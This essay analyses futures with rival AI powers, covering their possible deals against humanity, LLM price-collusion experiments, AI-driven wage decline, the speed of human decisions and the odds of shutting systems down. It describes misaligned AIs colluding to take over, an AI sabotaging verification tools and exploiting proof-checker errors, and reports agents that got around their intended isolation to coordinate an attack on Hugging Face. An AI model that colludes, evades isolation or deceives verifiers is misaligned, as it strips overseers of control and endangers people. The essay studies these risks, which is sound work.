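Rival AIs that each want to use the whole universe in their own way could still gain from a deal, though some people expect them to be permanent enemies. Each would prefer half of the universe, or an even chance of all of it, to destruction. Only AIs with exactly opposite goals would gain nothing from a deal. However, their alliances may not last. If two AIs cooperate only until one can defeat the other, they remain two powers, and one of them may need human help later. That would give people another opening, provided that the alliance had not already killed them or taken whatever they could offer.

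### Whether an AI would side with humans instead

Under Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". A commenter called GideonF doubted this, giving the example of three such AIs that would each get a third of future resources if they combined. One of them could instead offer humans 20% in return for help defeating the other two, and keep 80% for itself. If twice the resources were worth twice as much to it, it would prefer this plan as long as its chance of winning was above about 42%, since 42% of 80% is about a third.

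The comparison depends heavily on what humans offer. If people insisted on keeping half of all future resources, the AI would need a better than 67% chance of winning for siding with them to be the better choice. If they insisted on more than two thirds, it would do better with the other AIs even if victory with humans was certain. The other AIs could also respond by offering it a larger share. Finnveden agreed that his prediction was "not a slam dunk", but he thought it unlikely that humanity would credibly offer so much. Kokotajlo's discussion includes no example of how the offer would be made, and someone would have to make it on behalf of countries that disagree about a great deal.

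Ruthenis objected that people could not trust the AI either, because once it had won, they could not make it keep its promise. If they asked it for tools to verify that it was keeping the deal, it would design the tools to fail. Even a mathematical proof would not help, he argued, because the AI could exploit an error in the software that checked proofs, or choose to prove a statement that people would misunderstand.

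This objection assumes that the AI is far more capable than anything humans have to check it with. An AI only slightly ahead of human experts would find it much harder to plant a fault unnoticed. A third AI might also expose the fault if it stood to gain and had no secret deal with the first. People would therefore do better to build tools for checking such promises before they need an ally, while they can still test the tools on weaker systems.

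### Collusion in simulated markets

Researchers cannot yet observe superintelligences bargaining, but they have tested whether today's AI agents fix prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a common design. Firms compete for 300 rounds, each using its own language model to set prices. After setting a price each round, a model sees every firm's price and its own sales and profit. It also has a record of the last 100 rounds and its own notes from the previous round. The models can communicate only through their prices. Researchers compare the resulting prices with the competitive price, at which no firm would gain by changing its price alone, and with the higher price a monopoly would charge.

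Language models often keep prices high without any explicit agreement. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents, which cared about future profits, settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. In their written reasoning, they stressed the need to avoid price wars. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. When a patient agent was paired with a short-sighted one, prices were 10% above the competitive level. Language models could not sustain collusion against Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error using an older, simpler method, because those agents could not interpret the models' signals.

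*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that models selling goods in a simulated auction colluded more when they could message each other. GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though both models are now old. Sellers that colluded more often made less profit overall, so they were willing to collude but not yet good at it.

Collusion can also depend on whether the agents have dealt with each other before. In a pilot experiment in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents running on GPT-6-Luna competed in five markets and colluded in three of them within 30 rounds. The experimenters then continued each of those three markets for ten more rounds under each of three conditions, for a total of 30 rounds per condition. When they kept both agents, the pair colluded in all 30 rounds. When they replaced one agent with a fresh copy, the pair colluded in 9, and when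 they replaced both, in 1.

In this experiment, replacing agents ended the collusion because the new ones began by charging even more than a monopoly would, so customers gained nothing. The result is therefore weak evidence that people could break up a conspiracy by replacing its members, and it comes from only three markets.

The experiments support Ruthenis's claim that communication helps AIs combine, and suggest that larger and more varied groups of rivals have more trouble combining. But fixing prices is much easier than dividing the world. A firm that cheats can expect its rival to cut prices in the next round, and no single round matters much. A successful betrayal in a struggle for power could be final, so AIs would need stronger guarantees than the agents in these experiments had. More capable AIs might be able to provide them.

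### Agents that found each other

OpenAI's agents cooperated on a much larger scale in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. In less than a week the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned tasks to each other and reached results that none of them could have reached alone.

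In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra also describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents. They did not leave the work to the rest, and many were eager to help even when it did not raise their own scores.

One reply to Ruthenis is that companies need not run AIs in a way that lets them conspire. A company could have an AI handle one request at a time and then forget it, without knowing who sent it or which other AIs are working. Such a design would make a conspiracy much harder. But OpenAI had also intended its agents to work separately, and they found a way around that within hours. A plan that sets AIs against each other has to keep them apart even when they look for ways to communicate.

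The incident is nevertheless weak evidence about rivals. All the agents came from one developer, and Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, attributes most of the activity to a single internal model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also had much the same aim, to get a passing score on a test, and one agent's success did not harm another. By the definitions used for AI powers, many copies of a model with a shared goal are closer to one power than to 1,200.

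AIs from competing companies would have to cooperate without a common aim, and some would be worse off if the other side succeeded. The pricing experiments suggest that differences between agents can prevent cooperation, but a language model and a Q-learning agent probably differ much more than two companies' leading models do. Those models learn from similar data and can read and write the same languages, so they would at least understand each other's offers.

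## How competition among copyable AI workers shrinks the human share

Rival AI systems could leave humans with very little even without colluding. Ordinary competition for work might be enough, because a company can copy a trained AI worker in moments, while raising and educating a human worker takes about twenty years.

### Copying until the wage falls

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) works out what would happen to "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that would think and act like the originals. In one example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. The copy would know everything she knows and could start work at once. If it could earn enough to pay for its computer and still have a life worth living, she might well agree, and then agree to the next offer too. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers what they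 can all charge. Even if most uploads refused such offers, a few willing ones would be enough to soon bring wages close to the lowest that any of them would accept. A large fraction of contract lawyers would then be copies of the upload who accepted the lowest wage.

The owner of an ordinary AI system would not have to persuade it, and could keep adding copies as long as each earned more than it cost. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the sum of the cost of running the hardware for one worker, the cost of training divided by the number of copies, and the extra payoff needed to get two suppliers to compete.

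Suppose an AI lawyer costs $8 million to train, and each copy works 8,000 hours before a better model replaces it. Each copy's hardware costs 50 cents an hour, and suppliers want a profit of 10 cents an hour. The table shows the lowest hourly price they could charge, and what a person would earn at that price in a year of full-time work (2,000 hours).

| Copies at work | Training cost per hour | Lowest price per hour | Human's yearly pay at that price |
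|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10.00 | $10.60 | $21,200 |
| 1,000 | $1.00 | $1.60 | $3,200 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $0.70 | $1,400 |

A person who needs $10,000 a year to live could manage in the first row but not in the others. Cheap AI work would make many goods cheaper, but even if the cost of living fell by 80%, to $2,000, a year's work at 70 cents an hour would not cover it.

Thomas Malthus described a similar process in 1798, when he argued that population tends to grow until it has used up any improvement in living standards. Humans have escaped this for about two centuries because their economies have grown faster than their numbers. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. A population with families that size can grow by roughly 5% a year, which a fast economy could still outpace. Uploads, however, could multiply as fast as factories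 could build computers for them. The economist Anton Korinek draws the same parallel in JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides. In his account, workers were replaceable in the Malthusian age, became the bottleneck in the industrial age, and would be replaceable again in an age of AI.

Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17*. He assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly in a world with little regulation and strong property rights. Human wages then fall to about the price of the substitutes, which may be too little to live on, and the owners of capital, which includes AI, receive all the income.

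### Wages after full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages might reach that point. It divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine would need to do them. Machines take over the simplest tasks first. The economy still needs every task, so people who do the remaining ones are scarce and their pay rises. Eventually there are more people than the remaining tasks need, and the other workers have to compete with machines.

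Workers stop being scarce when the automated fraction of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that fraction is about 91%. In one example, wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before automation reaches 91%.

Korinek and Suh also simulate four futures. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising. If full automation arrives in 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while growth speeds up to 18% a year. If it arrives in five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last simulation, AI quickly automates a large part of the economy but a long tail of difficult tasks remains. Wages collapse at first and begin to recover around the ninth year,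 once investment has caught up. The recovery might not happen if an essential resource, such as minerals, were in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource and it receives 10% of income, labor stops being scarce after about 25 years even in the slow scenario.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, from work the economy could grow without, such as live performance. AI eventually does all the essential work, while people may keep some of the rest. In both kinds of work, a person's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Since computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

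Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly the human share of income might shrink. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a brain perhaps 10¹⁶. If replacing a worker took as much computation as a brain performs, replacing all 8 billion people would take about 80,000 times the world's current computing power. Labour could receive at most half of income once computers reached that level, and at most 1% once they reached 99 times that level. If computing power doubled every year, this would take about 16 years for the first limit and 23 for the second. Both would come sooner if AI needed less computation than a brain to replace a worker.

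Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If the wider economy paid them less than they could make there, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy already uses its resources as productively as it can. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But people in the zone would also need land and energy, and might have to bid against the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and rents combined would rise even if it did not, but in that case a worker who owned no land could still be worse off.

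The two models conflict less than they seem to. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages after full automation are the same as they would be with no automation, which is far below their peak. Restrepo likewise compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power. Neither result means workers would earn as much as they do now.

Trammell and Korinek think total wages could rise or fall, because they equal output, which would grow fast, multiplied by labour's share, which would shrink. If labour's share fell from 60% to 1%, total wages would rise by two thirds if output grew 100-fold, but halve if it grew only 30-fold.

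### What wage figures can reveal

Rising pay in 2026 would be weak evidence that workers are safe, because in both models wages can rise for years before automation is complete. In Restrepo's model, total wages rise throughout the transition if computing power limits automation. If the need for better algorithms limits it instead, some workers earn large premiums while others suddenly lose income.

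Labour's share of income gives an earlier warning. In Korinek and Suh's example, the share falls from 99% to about 78% as automation rises from 70% of tasks to 83%, while wages grow by half. The levels are unrealistic, but the example shows that labour's share can fall while wages are still rising. According to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, capital's share in developed countries has historically moved between 20% and 40%. A sustained rise well above 40% would suggest that something had changed.

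According to Trammell, that change might be that capital becomes able to keep adding value without more workers, so its income can outgrow wages indefinitely. When machines are almost useless without workers, investors who build more of them soon drive down their own returns and push up wages, so capital's share falls.

People might still prefer to pay other people for some work. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for humans, such as priest and judge, "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing. Sam Altman, as Mohseni reports, thinks people's care for each other gives humans a lasting advantage over AI. Restrepo doubts that this preference would hold back AI everywhere, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

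Jobs of this kind would move money between humans without bringing in any from AIs. If a rich investor hires a gardener, the gardener's wages come out of the investor's income, and humans as a group own no more than before. The human share would grow only if AIs also bought what people make or do.

### Income without work

People who couldn't live on their wages would need income from property or transfers. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that uploads would increase total wealth even as wages fell. Someone with shares in many kinds of business, including those that lent money to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. Econlib reports that he and a colleague came to agree that humans might keep a high standard of living while being vastly outnumbered by machines that earned only enough to keep running.

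This would not help people who own nothing but their ability to work. *Superintelligence 17* includes a proposal for governments to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18, with a temporary ban on selling them. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Hanson would tax copies rather than forbid them. The sums might be manageable, because if output grew 100-fold, 1% of it would equal all of today's output.

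The size of the payments would depend heavily on who qualified. Suppose a fund divides $80 trillion a year equally among 8 billion people, or $10,000 each. If 792 billion AI copies also qualified, everyone would get $100. Bostrom expects that if new minds can draw on a common pool, population will grow until resources limit it. His remedy is for whoever creates new minds to provide their resources.

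Like Kulveit and colleagues, Carvalho (2025) thinks elites have looked after people partly because they needed them. Without that need, he argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, elites would have no incentive to support a basic income and might try to undo earlier reforms such as public education. He considers this unlikely but catastrophic. Existing welfare states might be harder to dismantle than he fears, since people could still vote, but it would be much safer to set up a basic income while owners still needed workers.

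### A shrinking share of a growing total

Even people with plenty of property could lose ground. Suppose humans own 90% of all wealth and AIs control the other 10%, and AI wealth grows five percentage points a year faster. If growth compounds continuously, the human share after *t* years is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1e^(0.05*t*))

The table assumes that human wealth grows by 3% a year and AI wealth by 8%.

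| Years | Human share of all wealth | Human wealth compared with the start | AI wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 72% | 2 times | 7 times |
| 50 | 42% | 4 times | 55 times |
| 75 | 17% | 9 times | 403 times |
| 100 | 6% | 20 times | 2,981 times |

If humans and AIs both earned 8% on their investments, but humans spent five points of it on living while AIs reinvested everything, AIs would overtake humans in wealth after about 44 years without any theft. AIs would probably be thrifty, because Hanson expects copying to favour workers who give up whatever does not add to their long-term productivity.

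*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives other reasons to expect a gap, based on the decline of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, yet they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, often peacefully. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways, which they did not own. It would have been difficult for them to buy a share of every new firm, since firms often grew from a small loan and needed little outside money. Landowners also could not raise rents enough to capture all of a factory's profit, because they knew much less than its owner about what each site was worth.

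If 1% of the human share passed to AIs in each round of investment, humans would have lost about a third of their share after 40 rounds and nearly two thirds after 100. The decline could be much faster, since by the essay's estimate existing owners capture less than half of new value today. But the essay includes only losses, and humans could also gain share if people founded successful companies or AI companies failed.

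A tax could stop the decline. If AIs paid 1% of their wealth to humans each year, and humans saved it, the human share in the example would eventually settle at 20%. With a 2% tax, it would settle at 40%.

All this assumes that AIs can control wealth for themselves. If they remained property, humans would still own everything, although a few might own nearly all of it. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* therefore recommends preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. It argues that there is little direct commercial reason to build them, but warns that companies might end up creating them by gradually giving their AIs more autonomy.

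### Whether the share or the amount matters

After 100 years in the example, humans are twenty times richer and own 6% of the world's wealth. They could buy much better medicine, housing and protection against disease, but not necessarily more land. If land prices rose in line with total wealth, which is 316 times larger by then, humans' wealth would buy only about a sixteenth as much land as at the start.

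People can get more medicine as they grow richer, but how much influence they get, like how much land, depends on what they have relative to others. To win an election, a lawsuit or a war, they usually have to outspend or outfight someone, so having twenty times more than before does not help if the other side has three thousand times more. Britain's aristocracy lost much of its political power even though some of its old families are still among the richest in the country. The House of Lords could block almost any law until 1911, but since then it has only been able to delay most of them.

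The absolute amount matters when a defence has a fixed cost. A country that could afford a working nuclear deterrent would not need to match its rivals' spending. A small share can also be valuable if two larger powers are almost equally strong. For most other ways of regaining influence, the share matters more than the absolute amount.

The human share may overstate what humans could do. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that shareholders already have little control over their companies' managers, who know far more about the business. Owners of a company run by much faster and better-informed AIs might collect dividends for decades without being able to change what the company did. The point of no return could then come well before year 44.

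### Whether property rights would hold

So far, the law has protected what humans own. In his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argued that keeping such law matters more than giving robots the right values. Most of his students had said they wanted weak, short-lived robots, which he compared to wanting stupid, sickly immigrants. He thought people should want capable robots that obey the law, because robots' exact wishes hardly matter if they get what they want mainly through trade. He made small exceptions for robots that would crowd the hiking trails people use.

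In 1994, Hanson considered whether uploads might revolt. He argued that short people could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, partly because blond people might be the next victims. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations or masters and slaves. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and use the same courts and banks, and he warned against taxing them especially heavily.

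There are several reasons to doubt this. Short people know and need tall people, while humans living on dividends might do nothing that AIs needed. Laws can also take one group's property without endangering everyone else's. After the Second World War, Japan's government made landlords sell most of the farmland they rented out, for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, but other owners had little to fear. Hanson compared uploads to children, who could refuse to support their elders but generally do not. But children expect to grow old, and AIs would not expect to become human.

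Wealthy AIs would have their own reason to want secure property, and humans might benefit from the same laws. This protection would be strongest if many AIs owned things separately and feared each other, and would weaken if they merged, as Dai has argued. Mohseni treats the hope that law will protect humans as a hope that AI will stay subordinate, and expects it to fail if humans lose every means of enforcing the rules.

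Keeping the human share high could endanger peace between humans and AIs. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that humans could keep their share of a fast-growing economy only by capturing all the new value, but AIs that lost their whole surplus would have a clear reason to unite against humanity. A modest tax would provoke them less but would leave humans a smaller share. Humans could therefore be better off accepting 20% under a law that most AIs wanted to keep than insisting on 90% and risking a war.

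### The same pressures under a single power

If one power owned every AI worker, copying would not push prices down as it does under competition. The owner of the AI lawyer that costs 70 cents an hour could charge $50. Human lawyers could still earn a little less than $50, but clients would miss out on cheap legal advice and the owner would keep nearly all the gain. Competition lowers wages but gives customers cheap services. Hanson expected some families of copies to limit their own numbers for the same reason a monopolist does.

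A single power that people directed could also limit copying and tax AI wealth without losing business to rivals, which is the advantage Bostrom saw in a singleton.

The danger is that nobody could make the single power share what it collected. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Hanson's fair market had existed only where the powerful could not cheat. The reader thought a singleton would end that market, while many competing AIs might preserve it. A misaligned single power could also take everything at once. In the wealth example, humans keep most of the world's wealth for more than four decades under rivalry, and they could use that time to change the rules. People without property would have much less time, since in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario wages collapse after about three years.

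## Whether humans can decide fast enough to use an opening

The human share of wealth might take decades to shrink, but an opening that depends on a close contest between AI powers could disappear much sooner. Humans can use it only if they notice it, agree on what to do and act in time. Sienicki and Sienicki apply a similar test to human control of AI in general, asking whether people can assess what AI systems can do, recognise a dangerous process and step in while that still works.

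### Noticing, agreeing and acting

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives an idea of how long a government in a hurry takes to learn of a threat, choose a response and carry it out. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy heard about them two days later. He settled on a naval blockade four or five days after that and announced it on 22 October, and the navy had it in place on 24 October. The decision took nearly half of the ten days, although one man had the final say. Soviet crews kept working on the sites in the meantime.

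Fixed procedures usually slow agreement within institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Twenty governments with different interests would probably take even longer to agree.

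The cost of a delay depends on how fast the situation is changing. Suppose humans want to limit or bargain over something that doubles every *T* days, such as the number of data centres an AI power runs. During a delay of *D* days, it grows by a factor of

2^(*D*/*T*)

If governments take 30 days to decide whether to inspect 100 data centres, and the number of centres doubles every 60 days, they will have 141 to inspect by the time they decide. If the number doubles every 10 days, they will have 800. The table gives the growth for other delays.

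| Delay | Doubling every year | Doubling every 60 days | Doubling every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.00 times | 1.01 times | 1.07 times |
| 7 days | 1.01 times | 1.08 times | 1.6 times |
| 30 days | 1.06 times | 1.41 times | 8 times |
| 90 days | 1.19 times | 2.8 times | 512 times |

An opening can also close because one rival pulls ahead. In the coalition example, one AI power has 48% of the world's strength, another has 42% and humans have 10%, so either AI could win with human help. Suppose human strength stays the same while the larger AI doubles its strength every 10 days and the smaller one every 12. The larger AI would outweigh the other two together in less than four days. With doubling times of 60 and 72 days, this would take 22 days, and with 365 and 438 days, more than four months. Governments that need 30 days could use the opening only in the slowest of these cases.

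Haste can also make the decision worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Many of the president's advisers had at first wanted to bomb the missile sites.

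### Why rivals stop waiting for approval

Rivalry creates openings, but it also shortens the time for using them, because a side that waits for human approval falls behind one that does not. Suppose two AI powers each improve their systems in rounds that take a day and add 1% to their strength. After 360 days, a power that never waits is 36 times as strong as when it started. A power that spends a day getting approval for each round completes half as many rounds and is only six times as strong. If approval took an hour, the power that never waits would be only about 15% stronger than the other, so the pressure to drop human approval depends on how long approval takes compared with the work itself.

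Some military writing already argues that human decisions can be too slow. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* describes human review in some cyber operations as "the step that ensures we lose". In 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, told The Washington Times that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Fear of what a rival might do can be enough to create pressure to remove people from decisions. American commanders promise that people will keep the final say over strikes, but Task & Purpose asserts that China and Russia have no qualms about replacing human decision-makers.

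Rivals could all agree to keep human approval. Such a deal would be hard to check, since an inspector can count missiles or chips but can't easily tell whether an officer thought about a decision or just pressed a button.

A singleton would not have this problem. With no rival to overtake it, it could put every major decision to a vote and wait a year for the result, and the only loss would be a year's delay in the benefits. If people had built such a rule into its goals at the start, they could decide at their own speed. But a singleton may choose not to wait for humans, even if it could. People under a hostile singleton would also have limited time, especially in its early years, when it would be using each period of security to prepare a longer one.

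### The flash crash and the trading halts

Financial markets have already had to deal with machines that act faster than their supervisors. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The contracts were bets on the future level of an American share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. High-frequency traders were rapidly passing the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster.

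The disruption spread to other markets within minutes. Share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the regulators' findings reproduced by TraderPlanet (2010). More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier. People watching the market also lacked current prices, because for more than five minutes the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late or more, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010).

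The futures exchange already had an automatic rule that stopped the fall in its market by pausing trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover when trading resumed. Regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days. After five weeks they introduced the first new safeguard, a five-minute halt for any large company's shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. They published full findings after 147 days.

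Since 2013, all trading on US stock markets has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Regulators had set the thresholds years before, so nobody had to decide in the moment whether the fall was serious enough.

Halts can cause trouble too. On 24 August 2015, more than 1,200 halts in individual securities made it hard for traders to value funds that held the halted shares. The 2010 crash was also unusually easy to undo because the exchanges kept the records and had authority over everyone who traded, so they could cancel the most extreme trades after the market closed. Rival AI powers have no such authority over them, and a misaligned one would not accept having its victory reversed.

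### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The American war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows a military deciding much faster with AI while officially keeping people in charge. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the main targeting software, says it can now reach 5,000 targets in a day.

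The software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications. It suggests targets, ranks them and proposes which unit should attack and with what weapons. After a strike, the software can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI had cut work from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions.

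On the first day, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found that an American airstrike was responsible. Other counts are higher. Press reports citing American officials broadly agree that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard base, although part of it had long been a school.

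How far AI contributed is much less clear. According to a Bloomberg investigation that EconoTimes summarises, Maven recommended the site as a target, some staff trusted its recommendations too much, and the specialists who assess risks to civilians never looked at the target. But officials told the New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports a similar view. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. Nobody has published how long anyone spent on this target, or shown that a slower review would have saved the school. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final call, but that is his own assessment.

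At this pace, checking could easily become a formality. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier army exercise in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If a team of 20 split the work of approving 1,000 targets in a day, each person would have less than half an hour per target, even without sleep, and under six minutes if there were 5,000 targets.

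But reviewers can work side by side. Spending half an hour on each of 5,000 targets would take 2,500 hours, which about 310 people could cover in one eight-hour shift, and the American military could easily find that many. At this tempo, careful review depends largely on staffing. Extra staff would not help in a contest where a single decision must be made within seconds, because 300 people can't make one judgement 300 times faster than one person.

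People were also slow to learn from the mistake. The independent investigation's findings reached Cooper's command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. Bloomberg's sources blamed part of the delay on the midterm elections. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on protecting civilians, says the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. The stock market has had an automatic pause for years, but it responds to prices that everyone can see, while an army may not know for days that it has hit a school.

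### Factories and supply lines slow AI too

The doubling times in the table may be too short for anything physical. A chip factory usually takes several years to build, and a power station often takes longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, much less. If each round of expansion took 30 days of construction, waiting a day for approval would slow an AI power by only about 3%, and people could do much of the approval work during construction. If Davidson is right that a takeover would need years of construction, people would also have time for dozens of 30-day decisions.

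The Iran war gives this some support. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. The war had not ended after nine months, even though targets were chosen in seconds. Cooper says the campaign achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days, so the slow part was turning the strikes into a political result.

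However, an AI power can do some things without building anything. It can copy itself onto existing computers, break into other systems and persuade officials, and it might settle a deal with a rival AI in the time a government takes to arrange a meeting. Humans could therefore have years before robots outnumbered them but only days before two AIs stopped competing. AI could also speed up construction, although nobody knows by how much.

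### Rules agreed in advance

Trading halts act at machine speed because people agreed on the rules beforehand. Governments could prepare for openings in the same way. For example, if rival AI powers depended on human-run ports for only six weeks, governments that needed three months to respond would miss the opening. But if two of those months were spent agreeing on demands, governments that had settled their demands in peacetime could respond in one month, in time to use it.

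A standing rule works only if people can define the trigger in advance and measure it quickly. That is easy for a 7% fall in a stock index, but hard for the point at which two AI powers become evenly matched, which both would have reasons to hide. An AI that knew the rule could also stay just below the threshold, or cross it on purpose when a pause would help it. Governments would need a trigger they could observe from outside, such as electricity use or a request for access to a port, and would have to keep the power to carry out their threat. A trading halt also only gives people more time, and they would still have to decide how to use it.

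### AI advisers

AI could also speed up the human side. The Washington Institute reports that AI cut the time to get threat warnings to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a navy program cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. These tools help people notice what is happening and prepare options, but they have less effect on how long people take to agree.

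Suppose a 30-day response consists of 10 days to notice, 15 to agree and 5 to act. If advisers cut noticing to one day and halved the time for agreement, the response would take 13.5 days. During the response, something that doubled every 10 days would grow about 2.5-fold instead of eightfold. If governments had also agreed on terms in advance, the response would take six days and the growth would be about 1.5-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but expects human brains and institutional schedules to limit how fast people decide well.

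People could find it hardest to agree on whether an AI can be trusted. Kokotajlo thinks that if a company's AI were misaligned, some employees would conclude that it was, but that they could not convince enough of the others in time. An adviser could help them make their case only if people trusted it more than the suspected AI, and each rival would benefit from supplying the adviser.

An honest adviser can also be wrong. If Maven worked from outdated records at Minab, it would have passed on their error faster than people could. *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, in The Yeshiva World, reports that the American command has since begun using AI to verify intelligence as well. One proposal is to compare sites automatically with public maps, which could flag doubtful ones for a person to examine. The public information about Minab included signs of a school. Such a check is useful because it draws on a separate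 source. Governments that wanted advisers for a contest between AI powers would need similar independent checks, and would have to test them beforehand because testing during a six-week opening could use up most of it.

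## Whether many AI powers can be switched off or bargained with

A government that decided in time to act against an AI power could try to switch off its systems or bargain with it. Both are harder in some ways and easier in others when there are many AI powers.

### Stopping one system or many

If a single AI system ran everything, its operator could cut the power to its data centres without anyone else's agreement. But a system that powerful might already control the data centres, the guards and the communications. Suppose its operator is 90% likely to order a necessary shutdown, but there is a 60% chance that the system can ignore the order. The shutdown then has only a 36% chance of succeeding.

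Ten operators do no better, even if they all still control their own systems. If each is 90% likely to comply with a call to stop, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

| Operators who must all stop | Each 90% likely to comply | Each 99% likely to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

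If each of the ten systems also had a 10% chance of having escaped its operator, the chance of stopping them all would fall to 12%.

Operators' decisions would not be fully independent. A company that kept going while its competitors stopped could take their customers, so their promise to stop might make it less willing to stop. Governments can reduce the number of separate decisions by ordering operators to stop. If six of the operators were American and four Chinese, and each government independently had a 90% chance of ordering a stop and could enforce it, there would be an 81% chance that all ten stopped.

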